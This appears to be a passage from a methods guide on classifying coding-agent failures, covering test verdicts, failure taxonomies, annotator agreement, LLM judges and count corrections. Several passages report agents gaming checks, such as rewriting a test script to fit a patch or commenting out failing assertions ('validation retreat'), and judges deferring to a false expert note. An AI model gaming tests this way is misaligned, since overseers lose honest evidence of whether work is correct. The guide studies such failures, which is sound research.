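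One check for memorisation is to compare passing patches with the reference patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for refactoring tasks and found little sign of verbatim copying, though a model can remember the idea of a fix without copying its text. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the model in several isolated sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will come out the same each time. This won't help much with one-line fixes, where independent attempts would often agree even without memorisation.

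### When reviewers overrule the tests

A reviewer who overrules the tests is relying on their own judgement. The tests apply the same rule to every agent and were written before any of the runs. Reviewers know what they hope to find, and they disagree with each other. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements per patch, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

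This is a good reason to be careful, but not to accept every verdict. The tests also reflect a judgement, made by a developer who wanted to confirm one particular fix and wasn't considering other people's. A reviewer can easily see that `-X utf8` and `-Xutf8` do the same thing.

A more serious problem is that Jiang and colleagues re-examined only failures, so their corrections could only raise the pass rate. If 19.8% of their 657 accepted patches were also wrong, as Yu and colleagues found for leaderboard agents, the corrected rate would be about 63%, not 77.4%. The agents differ, so 63% isn't a real estimate, but correcting wrongly accepted patches could easily change the pass rate more than correcting wrongly rejected ones did. Reviewers should read a random sample of passing patches alongside the rejected ones, ideally without knowing the verdict or which model wrote the patch.

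Written criteria help with borderline cases. Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had read the issue, but not the tests or the reference patch, would pass. They don't count a fix as correct if it handles the literal example but leaves the same bug in closely related inputs. Under these criteria, the test for django-14771 is too strict, while the one for django-13023 is probably fair.

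Several reviewers should judge each case before they discuss it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had five engineers assess each flagged task from the description, tests and reference patch before they looked at the automated analysis. OpenAI sent disagreements for further review. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200, so the choice of reviewer affects the result even with a careful protocol.

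When reviewers can't settle a dispute by discussion, they can sometimes settle it by running code. To show that a pass is false, a reviewer can write a test for behaviour requested in the issue and show that the patch fails it. To show that a fail is false, they can loosen the disputed check and confirm that the loosened test still fails on the unfixed code. Cases that remain unclear should keep an "uncertain" label, and the published data should include both the harness's original verdict and the reviewers' verdict, so that readers who disagree can redo the count.

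## Building a failure taxonomy

Once analysts have confirmed that runs failed, they need categories for sorting the failures. No standard categories exist, so most teams make their own. Liu and colleagues, whose sample of 150 issues came up earlier, describe their process in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

### How Liu and colleagues built theirs

In a pilot, two PhD students, each with more than seven years of Python experience, separately read 50 randomly chosen failed runs from OpenHands. They used *open coding*, which means writing a short description of each problem that stays close to the record, without a preset list of labels. In *AgentRx* (2026), a similar project covering several kinds of agent, annotators also noted the step number and a reason for each failure.

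The next step is to group the descriptions. In the task django-16454, the agent's patch failed its tests, so the agent rewrote the test script, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage". An annotator might code this as "changes the test to fit the patch". Runs in which the agent comments out a failing assertion or loosens a condition get similar codes. Liu and colleagues grouped such cases under "validation retreat", which they then placed in a broader category, "iteration anomalies", along with repeating the same edit and jumping between unrelated strategies.

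The two students compared their groupings, merged the ones that overlapped and clarified vague definitions. After about 100 person-hours, they had nine preliminary categories in a *codebook*, the written definitions that annotators follow.

Four annotators then applied the codebook to the full sample of 150 issues. A web page showed them each round of a run, with the agent's stated reasoning, its action and the tool's output. Two annotators independently assigned each case one or more failure modes, marked the step where the critical failure emerged, and recorded its causes and effects. If nothing in the codebook fitted, they could propose a new category or a changed definition, and all four annotators reviewed proposals as they came in. Each pair first tried to settle its own disagreements. Fewer than 8% of cases went to a group discussion, where a senior author made the final decision.

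This second stage took about 620 person-hours, which brings the total to 720. It produced 342 "failure instances" and a taxonomy with three phases, nine categories and 25 subcategories.

| Phase | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Issue misleading | A bad suggestion in the issue sends the agent to the wrong code |
| Localization | Superficial information matching | The agent follows keywords, example code or an error trace to the wrong place |
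| Repair | Fix strategy defects | The plan is wrong, for example hiding a crash instead of fixing its cause |
| Repair | Implementation details defects | The plan is sound but the code has errors |
| Repair | Incomplete repair | The patch leaves out other code that also has to change |
| Repair | Issue interference | A bad suggestion in the issue leads to a flawed patch |
| Iterative verification | Reproduction or verification failure | The agent can't run a valid test, or misreads the result |
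| Iterative verification | Iteration anomalies | The agent loops, switches plans blindly or weakens the tests |
| Iterative verification | Context amnesia | The agent loses track of its goal or its own edits |

Open coding comes from *grounded theory*, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe three layers of coding in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. Open coding labels the incidents in each document, axial coding links the labels across documents and groups them into categories, and theoretical coding connects the categories into one account of the phenomenon. Researchers also choose new cases during the analysis to test their current categories. *Thematic analysis* is a related but looser method that looks for recurring themes and doesn't have to produce a theory. Liu and colleagues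 use some terms from grounded theory, but their work is closer to thematic analysis because they fixed their sample in advance and ended with a classification.

### Starting from the data or from existing categories

Building a taxonomy from the data takes a lot of work, and every team that does it ends up with its own category names. A team can instead borrow categories from earlier work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers and merges them into six clusters. The list includes the categories of MAST, a taxonomy for systems of several cooperating agents. The paper presents the agreement among earlier taxonomies as better evidence than the internal consistency of any one team. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the clusters came from merging those same categories and so would be expected to fit them.

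Borrowed categories also miss the failures that the original taxonomy missed. Lu and colleagues built a system that uses language models for qualitative coding, and compared its categories with taxonomies that human experts had made for three benchmarks, none of them about software engineering. The system recovered between 73% and 91% of the failure modes in the human taxonomies. It also produced 17 categories with no human counterpart. Two graduate students judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one of them, the agent announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. The human taxonomy had no category for this because it sorted failures by the part of the agent responsible, and this one falls between planning and execution.

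Lu and colleagues produced a full codebook for SWE-agent runs for $1.91, far less than 720 person-hours would cost. But language models did every stage of the coding and could share the same blind spots. Lu and colleagues recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

Some teams combine the two approaches. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety incidents with coding assistants, the first author drew up a codebook from failure modes in the literature, such as invented package names. The annotators applied it and used open coding for anything new. This is probably the best default, because it makes results comparable with earlier work where the categories match, without forcing other failures into those categories.

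### One label per run or several

Jiang and colleagues give each failed run a single label, for the earliest breakdown that they judge to have caused the failure. The shares therefore add up to 100%, but annotators have to make a causal judgement about every run, and later errors go uncounted. If an agent misreads the issue and then ignores a failing test, the label records only the misreading, so ignored tests will look rarer than they are.

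Liu and colleagues allow several labels per run, which keeps both errors but makes percentages harder to read. Suppose 100 failed runs receive 150 labels, and 60 of the runs contain a loop. Looping appears in 60% of failed runs but makes up 40% of labels. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, reports the share of labels and notes that it is not a share of runs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide by episodes instead. They studied 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against a coding agent, and the shares of their symptom categories add up to 131%. Either method is fine, but percentages from one can't be compared directly with percentages from the other.

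Liu and colleagues' 342 instances are probably failed runs rather than labels, though this isn't obvious. Their three tools failed 736 times in total on the 329 issues from which the sample was drawn, so a random 150 of those issues should contain about 336 failed runs, which is very close to 342. If the instances are failed runs, the number of labels must be higher.

Allowing multiple labels also means that an annotator who reads more closely will find more to label. One remedy is a rule for when to add a second label. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering-simulation code, allows several labels only when each one marks a distinct problem with its own evidence.

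Taxonomy designers must also decide whether categories can overlap. In sympy-12420, a mathematics function crashed, and the agent added code to handle the error at the point of the crash. The real fault was in another file, which had passed the function an empty list of terms. Liu and colleagues classify this under localization, because the error trace led the agent to the wrong file. It fits their definition of "evasive repair" just as well, since the agent suppressed a symptom. An annotator who assigns both labels counts the same mistake twice.

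Exclusive categories avoid this, but they need rules for borderline cases. Jiang and colleagues use one to separate "incomplete scope" from "incomplete logic". A failure counts as incomplete scope if the fix needed changes in a place the agent neither inspected nor modified, and as incomplete logic if the agent edited the right places but missed an edge case.

People could still disagree about how to apply this rule. In astropy-14182, the issue asked for a way to write tables with extra header rows. Claude changed the code that writes the tables but not the code that reads them, so the program crashed when it read its own output. Jiang and colleagues call this incomplete logic. The reference patch adds a separate `read` method. If a method counts as a place and Claude never looked at how reading works, the same rule would make this a failure of scope. The definition should have stated whether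 "place" means a file or a function.

### Symptom, stage or cause

A failure label can describe what visibly went wrong (the symptom), when it went wrong (the stage), or why (the cause). Many taxonomies mix these, which makes their percentages hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues sort failures by stage first, which splits one cause across two categories. A misleading suggestion in the issue appears as "issue misleading" if it sends the agent to the wrong code, and as "issue interference" if it leads to a bad patch. To measure how often misleading suggestions cause failures, a reader has to combine the two categories and count runs with both labels only once.

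The mixture matters more in Jiang and colleagues' taxonomy. Their "Validation & Harness Constraints" stage combines the 40 rejections that they blame on the tests with 21 real mistakes by the agents. Some of those mistakes are regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work.

In astropy-8872, for instance, the library was converting half-precision numbers to a larger type when it should have left them unchanged. Claude's patch converts everything to floating point unless it is already a floating-point or complex number. The patch fixes the reported bug but also converts boolean arrays, which breaks an existing test. The developers' patch converts only integers. Claude's rule was too broad, and the harness correctly rejected the patch. This failure would fit Jiang and colleagues' category "Incorrect Strategy / Side Effects", which belongs to another stage, "Strategy & Logic".

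Moving all 21 failures to Strategy & Logic would raise that stage from 37% of failures to 46% and lower the validation stage from 25% to 16.5%. It would also weaken one of the paper's arguments. About 25% of each model's failures fall in the validation stage, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the cause is rigid tests rather than weaknesses in particular models. But about a third of the failures in that stage are unrelated to rigid tests.

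The cleanest solution is to label symptom and cause separately, as Tang and colleagues do. Separate labels also show how much harder causes are to establish. Only 0.34% of their episodes have the symptom "other", while 27% have the cause "cannot determine", and their annotators agreed less often about causes.

Some of the causes they do assign don't explain much. Their most common symptom is that the agent violated an explicit constraint, and they attribute 74% of those cases to "instruction-following failure", which nearly restates the symptom.

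*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for security vulnerabilities, codes activities for each turn and the obstacle that stopped the agent once for each failed run. The paper calls these obstacles observed blockages, not causes.

Other researchers classify failures by cause. Zhao and colleagues use three groups: *epistemic* errors, where the agent ignored or misread information it had; *competence* errors, where it lacked the knowledge or skill it needed; and obstacles in the environment. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, links failures to missing abilities such as self-correction and keeping track of the current state. These labels are more useful for deciding what to train, but they are harder to infer from the trajectory because the same bad action could come from several different weaknesses.

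### One failed run, three taxonomies

One GPT-5 run in Jiang and colleagues' study shows how much the choice matters. In the task, scikit-learn-13135, a function that divides numbers into bins sometimes produced bin edges in the wrong order. GPT-5 found the cause and the right fix, which was to sort the cluster centres that the function uses to calculate the edges. It tried to insert the new line with `sed`, a command-line text editor, but its search pattern didn't match the text in the file, so the command changed nothing and still reported success. When the error persisted, GPT-5 decided that its idea had been wrong. It sorted the finished edges instead, and the run failed.

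Jiang and colleagues label this a tool failure. The other two labels below are the ones that seem to best fit the published definitions.

| Taxonomy | Label | Group | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool failure / silent state hallucination | Implementation & Execution | An editing tool that reports when nothing has changed |
| Liu and colleagues | Blind strategy switching | Iterative verification | A reviewer that questions sudden changes of plan |
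| Zhao and colleagues | False premise | Epistemic | A habit of checking assumptions before acting on them |

Other labels are defensible. Liu and colleagues' "context amnesia" also fits, since GPT-5 lost track of what was in the file. Under Zhao and colleagues' definitions, an annotator could choose "capability limitation", which covers a reasonable plan that the agent carries out incorrectly. That would move the run from the epistemic group to the competence group, and the paper's main comparison is between those two groups.

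Two studies can classify this run differently even if they agree on what happened. Jiang and colleagues count it as one of only four failures in implementation and execution, and conclude that agents rarely fail at this stage. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the same run would be further evidence that agents go wrong while testing and revising their work. When two studies report different main problems, readers should compare the definitions before concluding that the agents differ.

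### Has the taxonomy found everything?

Liu and colleagues report that their refined codebook covered all 150 cases without any new categories, which they call "theoretical saturation". *AgentRx* makes a similar claim, as do Tang and colleagues after three rounds of revision.

"Saturation" originally had a more demanding meaning. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) quotes Glaser and Strauss's definition, under which a category is saturated when new data no longer help to develop its properties. Researchers were supposed to look for the most varied cases they could find before deciding this. The paper distinguishes this from the point at which no new codes appear, which is closer to what the agent studies report. A random sample of runs by three tools on one benchmark does little to test the categories against varied cases.

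Even the weaker claim has a statistical limit. If a failure mode occurs in a share *p* of all failures, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a failure mode that never appeared in 150 runs could still make up about 2% of failures. The limit is a little lower for Liu and colleagues' own pool of 329 issues, because their sample covers almost half of it. A mode that affects four of those issues has about a 9% chance of not appearing in the sample. For issues outside the pool, 2% is the better guide, provided they resemble the issues in it.

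The rule applies to each failure mode separately, so a sample can miss several modes that each cause less than 2% of failures. A mode that causes 1% of failures has a 22% chance of being absent from 150 failed runs. If there are ten such modes, the sample will miss about two of them on average.

The claim also depends on what "refined" means. Annotators could propose new categories throughout the second stage, so the final codebook was bound to cover all 150 cases. Knowing how many changes they made, and when they made the last one, would be more informative. Some of the cases also would not have been new, because about 23 of the 50 pilot runs would have reappeared in the main sample unless Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded them.

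Annotators may also have filed new kinds of failure under old names. A label like "logic errors" can cover many different failures, and picking the nearest label takes less effort than writing a proposal for three colleagues to review. Saunders and colleagues call saturation a "direct and automatic consequence" of coding decisions, so it can't also serve as evidence that those decisions were good.

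Lu and colleagues' system provides a rare test of this. It treats a codebook as saturated, and stops, when fewer than 20% of its changes to the codebook add a category in each of two consecutive rounds. Its normal instructions are to merge a new category into an existing one wherever it can, and with these it produced 20 categories on SWE-agent runs. With instructions that favoured neither merging nor adding, it produced 26 and still met the saturation criterion.

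In the system's log, a category called "edit application errors" started with 9 examples of edits that the tool rejected or that immediately broke the code. By the tenth version it had 84 examples, after the system had merged ten proposed categories into it. One of those covered misdirected or speculative editing, but an edit based on a guess isn't obviously the same problem as an edit with bad indentation.

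A better way to report saturation is to publish how many new categories each batch of cases added. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes an earlier version of this idea, which divides the number of themes found so far by the number found in the whole sample. The result is easy to plot, but the total is known only at the end and excludes any themes the sample missed.

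### Judging a taxonomy

Clear boundaries are the easiest quality to check. The codebook for *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* gives each category a description, criteria for when to apply it and when not to, and examples. The exclusion criteria matter most, because annotators rarely disagree about typical cases. A good test is whether someone who didn't help write the codebook puts the same runs in the same categories as those who did.

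Coverage is hard to judge from the size of the "other" category. Zhao and colleagues put only 0.6% of their failures there, or about 7 runs out of 1,184. This suggests that their categories leave few gaps, but the categories could also be very broad. Their taxonomy also has no category for unknown causes. They had complete trajectories, while Tang and colleagues often had only a partial log, so it makes sense that they could identify more causes, but it is hard to believe that the cause was clear in practically every run. A taxonomy of causes should have separate categories for failures that fit nowhere else and failures that nobody can explain.

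Applying the categories to a different agent is a stronger test of coverage. Liu and colleagues based their first codebook entirely on OpenHands. Agentless has no loop of testing and revising, so their third phase doesn't apply to it. They couldn't notice failures specific to its fixed steps until the second stage.

Finally, a taxonomy should suit its purpose. If the aim is to improve an agent, failures in the same category should call for roughly the same remedy. Lu and colleagues criticise a human-made category called "inefficient plan" because it combines several problems with different remedies. In one of these, an agent switches between pages of search results and new searches without learning from either. If the aim is to predict failure, a category only has to be more common in failed runs than in successful ones, even if no one knows how to fix it.

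Liu and colleagues used their taxonomy to guide a second agent, which they added to OpenHands to review its work. They gave this reviewer the name and explanation of every failure mode. Together, the two agents solved 24 of the 108 sampled issues that OpenHands had failed to solve alone. The result is encouraging, but they didn't test a reviewer without the taxonomy, so the benefit may have come from having a reviewer at all. OpenHands might also have solved some of the 24 on a second try.

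## Labelling runs and measuring the reliability of the labels

Researchers have two annotators label the same runs separately, then compare the labels to check whether different readers apply the codebook the same way.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators read 100 failed runs and mark the ones in which the agent got stuck in a loop.

| | Second annotator: loop | Second annotator: no loop | Total |
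|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: loop | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| First annotator: no loop | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

They agree on 85 runs, but some of that agreement could be luck. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "loop" on 0.28 × 0.27 = 7.6% of runs and "no loop" on 0.72 × 0.73 = 52.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining 40 points the annotators achieved:

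κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many papers call anything above 0.6 "substantial", following a 1977 scale whose creators, Richard Landis and Gary Koch, admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. The 0.62 is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.80.

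Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. For example, two annotators might both mark a rarer failure mode in 2 runs, while the first alone marks it in 4 others and the second alone marks it in 3. They agree on 93% of runs, but chance agreement is now about 90%, so kappa is only 0.33. Some researchers treat this as a defect of kappa. Tang and colleagues therefore report plain percent agreement, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) adds an adjusted kappa that corrects for unbalanced labels. With two categories, the adjusted figure is just twice the raw agreement minus one (0.86 here), so it adds no information. The low kappa seems like a fair warning, because both annotators marked only 2 of the 9 runs that at least one of them marked.

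In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled 42 trajectories from reasoning tasks outside coding, using 17 error codes. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but kappa was 0.47, which implies chance agreement of about 75%. When one person assigned an error code, the other assigned the same code only a little over half the time.

Overall kappa can also be good even when the labels for one category are unreliable. Liu and colleagues report kappas of 0.72 to 0.77 between pairs of annotators, calculated over all the failure modes together. The labels for a rare mode such as context amnesia could be much less reliable.

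Annotators can agree on a wrong label. In pylint-4661, GPT-5's patch followed the issue, but the test accepted only a different folder. Annotators who trusted the test would all agree that the agent had made a mistake.

Finally, kappa has to come from the labels annotators chose before discussing them, because once they have settled every disagreement, they agree on 100% of runs however unclear the codebook is. Liu and colleagues calculated theirs before reconciliation. But two of their four annotators had written the first version of the codebook together, so they probably shared some understanding of the categories that the written definitions leave out.

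### Handing the labelling to a language model

For large collections, many researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a trajectory and chooses labels from the codebook. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold, describes an early case. The team gave GPT-4o the trajectory, the agent's patch and the reference patch for each of 248 failed runs, and asked it to choose one of nine categories. They also labelled 15 of the runs themselves, and the judge matched 13 of their labels (87%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

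Deng and colleagues cite that 87% in support of their own judge for SWE-bench Pro, but their procedure was very different. They used GPT-5, a different list of categories, and only the last 20 turns of each run, and they don't mention showing the judge the reference patch. Their labels may be more accurate, because GPT-5 understands code much better than GPT-4o. But in a run of 50 turns, the judge isn't given the first 30, when the agent usually decides what the problem is and which file to edit. Deng and colleagues chose 20 turns because the resulting labels matched human checks better than those from 10 or 40 turns, but they don't report how closely the labels matched.

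The judge wrote a paragraph of reasoning before choosing each label. The shares below are calculated over all of a model's labelled runs, including those without a submitted patch.

| Model | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool use | Context overflow | Stuck in loop | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 23% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 8% | 70% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
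| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 3% | 5% | 32% | 19% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 39% | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 26% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 23% | 42% | 1% | 10% | 12% |

The largest differences would remain even if the judge mislabelled many runs. For example, the judge would have to be wrong about more than half of GPT-5's runs for tool use to be no more common in GPT-5's failures than in Opus 4.1's.

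The SWE-bench Pro table has only three categories for runs without a patch: tool use, context overflow and loops. Unlike the SWE-agent analysis, it has no category for running out of budget, so some runs that hit the two-dollar cap may have been labelled as tool use. All 220 of GPT-4o's runs without a patch received that label. The judge also often failed to assign a specific category to Claude Sonnet 4's failed patches, labelling 147 of the 235 as "other".

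*SWE-smith* (2025) labels failures with fixed rules instead of a judge. If the agent submitted a patch that changed every file in the reference patch, the failure is an "incorrect edit", and if it missed at least one, the failure is "incorrect localization". If the agent hit a limit before editing any source file, the label depends on whether it had tried to run tests. These rules always assign the same label to the same run, so they are perfectly reliable, but the label can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues found 13 issues where the developers changed several files and Agentless still passed the tests. In 12 of them, Agentless had edited a single file, so an agent can evidently leave out some of the developers' files and still be looking in the right place.

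MAST, the taxonomy for cooperating agents mentioned earlier, combines human and machine labelling. Mert Cemri and colleagues worked out its 14 failure modes by hand, then used a language model to apply them to more than 1,600 traces. This makes good use of people's time, since defining a category is harder than recognising it. The larger collection reduces sampling error, but if the model misunderstands a category, it will repeat the mistake throughout the collection.

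### How accurate are current judges?

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Three people checked a judge's diagnoses of the stage at which 50 SWE-bench runs failed. Their agreement with the judge ranged from 87.5% to 100%, with kappas of 0.81 to 1.00. However, each person labelled a separate set of only 16 or 17 diagnoses, so the study could not measure how well they agreed with each other. The stage of a failure is also one of the easier things to label.

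Judge models do worse when they have to follow a whole run. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 instances from coding agents, and the majority label served as the standard. The three judge models agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted the machine's resources. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action across a long log.

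The causes of failures are also hard to label consistently. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, gave several judge models the same final answers and failure definitions, but the models labelled the detailed causes differently.

Tang and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown for coding agents. Two researchers labelled 100 of the episodes of developer pushback, then reconciled their labels to form the reference standard. The judge, GPT-5.4, averaged 82% accuracy against that standard, while agreement between the two researchers was 78%. These figures don't establish that the judge is as good as a person, because only the judge was compared with the reconciled labels.

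However, the two figures measure different things. When the researchers agreed, both presumably matched the final label, and when they disagreed, one of them could still match it. If they agreed on 65% of episodes, each would match the final label about 82% of the time on average. The third column of the table shows the result of this calculation for four of the six labels.

| Label | Agreement between the two people | Average person against final label (estimated) | Judge against final label |
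|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 79% | 90% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 82% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 86% | 64% |
| Whether resolved | 92% | 96% | 96% |

In this comparison, the judge matches a person only on the easiest label. The estimate favours the two researchers because they helped write the final labels, but the gaps for cause and severity are too large to ignore. *AlphaDiana* compares the judge more fairly, against each person's own labels. Its judge agreed with the two annotators 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, about as well as they agreed with each other.

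### Judges that know the expected answer

What an LLM judge reads before it starts can also sway its verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and inspect files. After a judge had assessed a run, they asked it to assess the same run again, this time with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert.

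The notes affected verdicts less on SWE-bench Verified, where the judge can run tests, than on some of the other datasets. But they also affected failure labels. Brown and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a fixed list of error categories, nine of them for SWE-bench Verified. The judge marked more categories when a note claimed that a category was present than it did without the note. Confident wording had a stronger effect than tentative wording, and a request to check for a category had a much smaller effect.

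A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the cases where a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

Failure analysts often give the judge a strong hint unintentionally by showing it only failed runs and asking what went wrong. This encourages the judge to find a fault even when the harness failed a run incorrectly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), discussed in the next section, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled runs without seeing their outcomes and found no mistake in more than a third of the failed ones. An analyst may have good reasons to reveal the outcome, but the judge should at least have the option to report no error.

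*SWE-Touch* (2026) has a sensible design. The judge must name one alternative label and explain why it rejected it. An adjudicator then uses the original evidence to resolve any differences between this judgement and a second, independent one. The adjudicator is reminded that both may be wrong, must cite specific events in the trajectory, and can answer "insufficient evidence". This should catch careless mistakes, but it won't catch a misunderstanding that both judgements share, which is likely if they come from the same model.

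### When a model writes the first draft

Human annotators can also be swayed by draft labels. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels and supporting evidence for each trajectory. Two people then read the full trajectory, checked the evidence and settled on the final labels. For the failed runs, their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. These are higher than Liu and colleagues' values, but starting from the same draft may have raised the annotators' agreement.

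Giving annotators the same draft labels can raise kappa without making anyone more accurate. Suppose the two annotators in the loop example receive the same draft labels and accept them without much thought on 60 of the 100 runs. On the other 40, they judge for themselves and agree 85% of the time, as before. They now agree on 94 runs, and kappa rises from 0.62 to about 0.85.

There is good evidence that people defer to draft labels in at least some settings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled themes in community conversations. When the workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, all five people assigned to a quote chose GPT-4's suggested label 8% of the time. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, this rose to 38%.

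The suggestions changed the results as well as the agreement. The number of quotes assigned to one theme rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

These were crowdworkers making subjective judgements about short texts. Zhao and colleagues' annotators were probably less easily influenced because they had test output and error messages to check. In a smaller study, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreement fell only slightly when they worked without the model's labels. They also took about 50% longer without them, and the time saved is the best argument for using drafts. But with only two annotators and 40 texts, the study is weak evidence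 compared with Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

The published kappas don't measure how much the draft influenced Zhao and colleagues' annotators. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by withholding the draft for a random set of runs and comparing both the kappas and the mix of labels. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) includes a check along these lines. It reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and a language model, and describes them as human–LLM agreement. A second person then annotated 150 failure episodes without seeing any earlier labels. Another option, used in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), is to reveal the model's labels only after the annotators have recorded their own. The annotators can still notice something they missed, and their first labels remain independent.

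### Correcting the count

Suppose a judge flags 80% of the runs that contain a loop (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90% of the runs that don't (its *specificity*). If it flags 14% of a large collection, only 5.7% of the runs in the collection actually contain loops.

In 1,000 runs, 57 would contain a loop, and the judge would catch about 46 of them. It would also wrongly flag 94 of the other 943, so two thirds of the 140 flagged runs would be false alarms. The judge labels 89% of all runs correctly, but it more than doubles the apparent frequency of loops, from 5.7% to 14%.

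The flagged share consists of true cases that the judge catches and other runs that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 0.057

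The problem seems to affect Tang and colleagues' results. They report that the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, which is probably too high. At that rate, the judge should have given this label to about 90 of the 100 episodes in the checked sample, but it matched the final severity label on only 64. Even if all 64 matches were for this label, and the researchers also gave it to the 10 episodes where the judge chose something else, the share would be 74%. At the top of the accuracy estimate's margin of error, it would still be only 83%.

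Using the formula requires estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates, which can be large. If the 90% specificity came from 100 hand-labelled runs without loops, its 95% interval would be about 84% to 96%. With 14% of runs flagged, the true share of runs with loops could then be anywhere from zero to 13%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero when the flagged share is below the judge's false-alarm rate.

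The correction becomes less stable as the judge gets weaker, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the intervals can widen sharply. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in a system for customer transactions. If such a judge never raised a false alarm and flagged 10% of runs, the true share of defective runs would be 50%. If it flagged none, its labels would give almost no information about how common the defects were.

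*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random subsample, and the judge labels everything. The estimate starts from the people's result and adjusts it:

true share ≈ human share in subsample + λ × (judge's share in the other runs − judge's share in subsample)

Suppose people find loops in 6% of a random sample of 200 runs, and the judge flags 15% of that sample and 14% of the remaining runs. The sample seems to contain slightly more loops than the full collection, so the estimate should come down a little. The weight λ determines how much, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this judge, the best value is about 0.31, which gives 6% − 0.31 × (15% − 14%) ≈ 5.7%.

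A judge this weak doesn't help much. Even with unlimited machine-labelled runs, adding its labels to the 200 hand labels would make the estimate only about as precise as 256 hand labels would. Setting λ to 1, as the original version of the method does, would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. A few hundred careful hand labels may be enough to measure how common one rare failure mode is. The judge is still useful for finding examples to read.

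Both methods need extra care when researchers compare agents, because a judge may label one agent's trajectories more accurately than another's. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates an annotator that is 93.8% accurate overall but misses 3% of true cases in one group and 30% in another. If two agents each looped in 20% of their runs, and the judge made those errors and no false alarms, it would report 19.4% for one agent and 14% for the other. Correcting both figures with the same average sensitivity would not remove the false difference. The hand-labelled subsample therefore has to include enough runs from each agent to correct each agent's figure separately. The people labelling it shouldn't see the judge's labels first.

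## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Some failed runs have one clearly bad step. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an agent fixing a parameter-validation bug made a typo in an error message at turn 6, and the run failed because a hidden test checked the wording. When the agent resumed from a different turn-6 edit that happened to have the right wording, the run passed.

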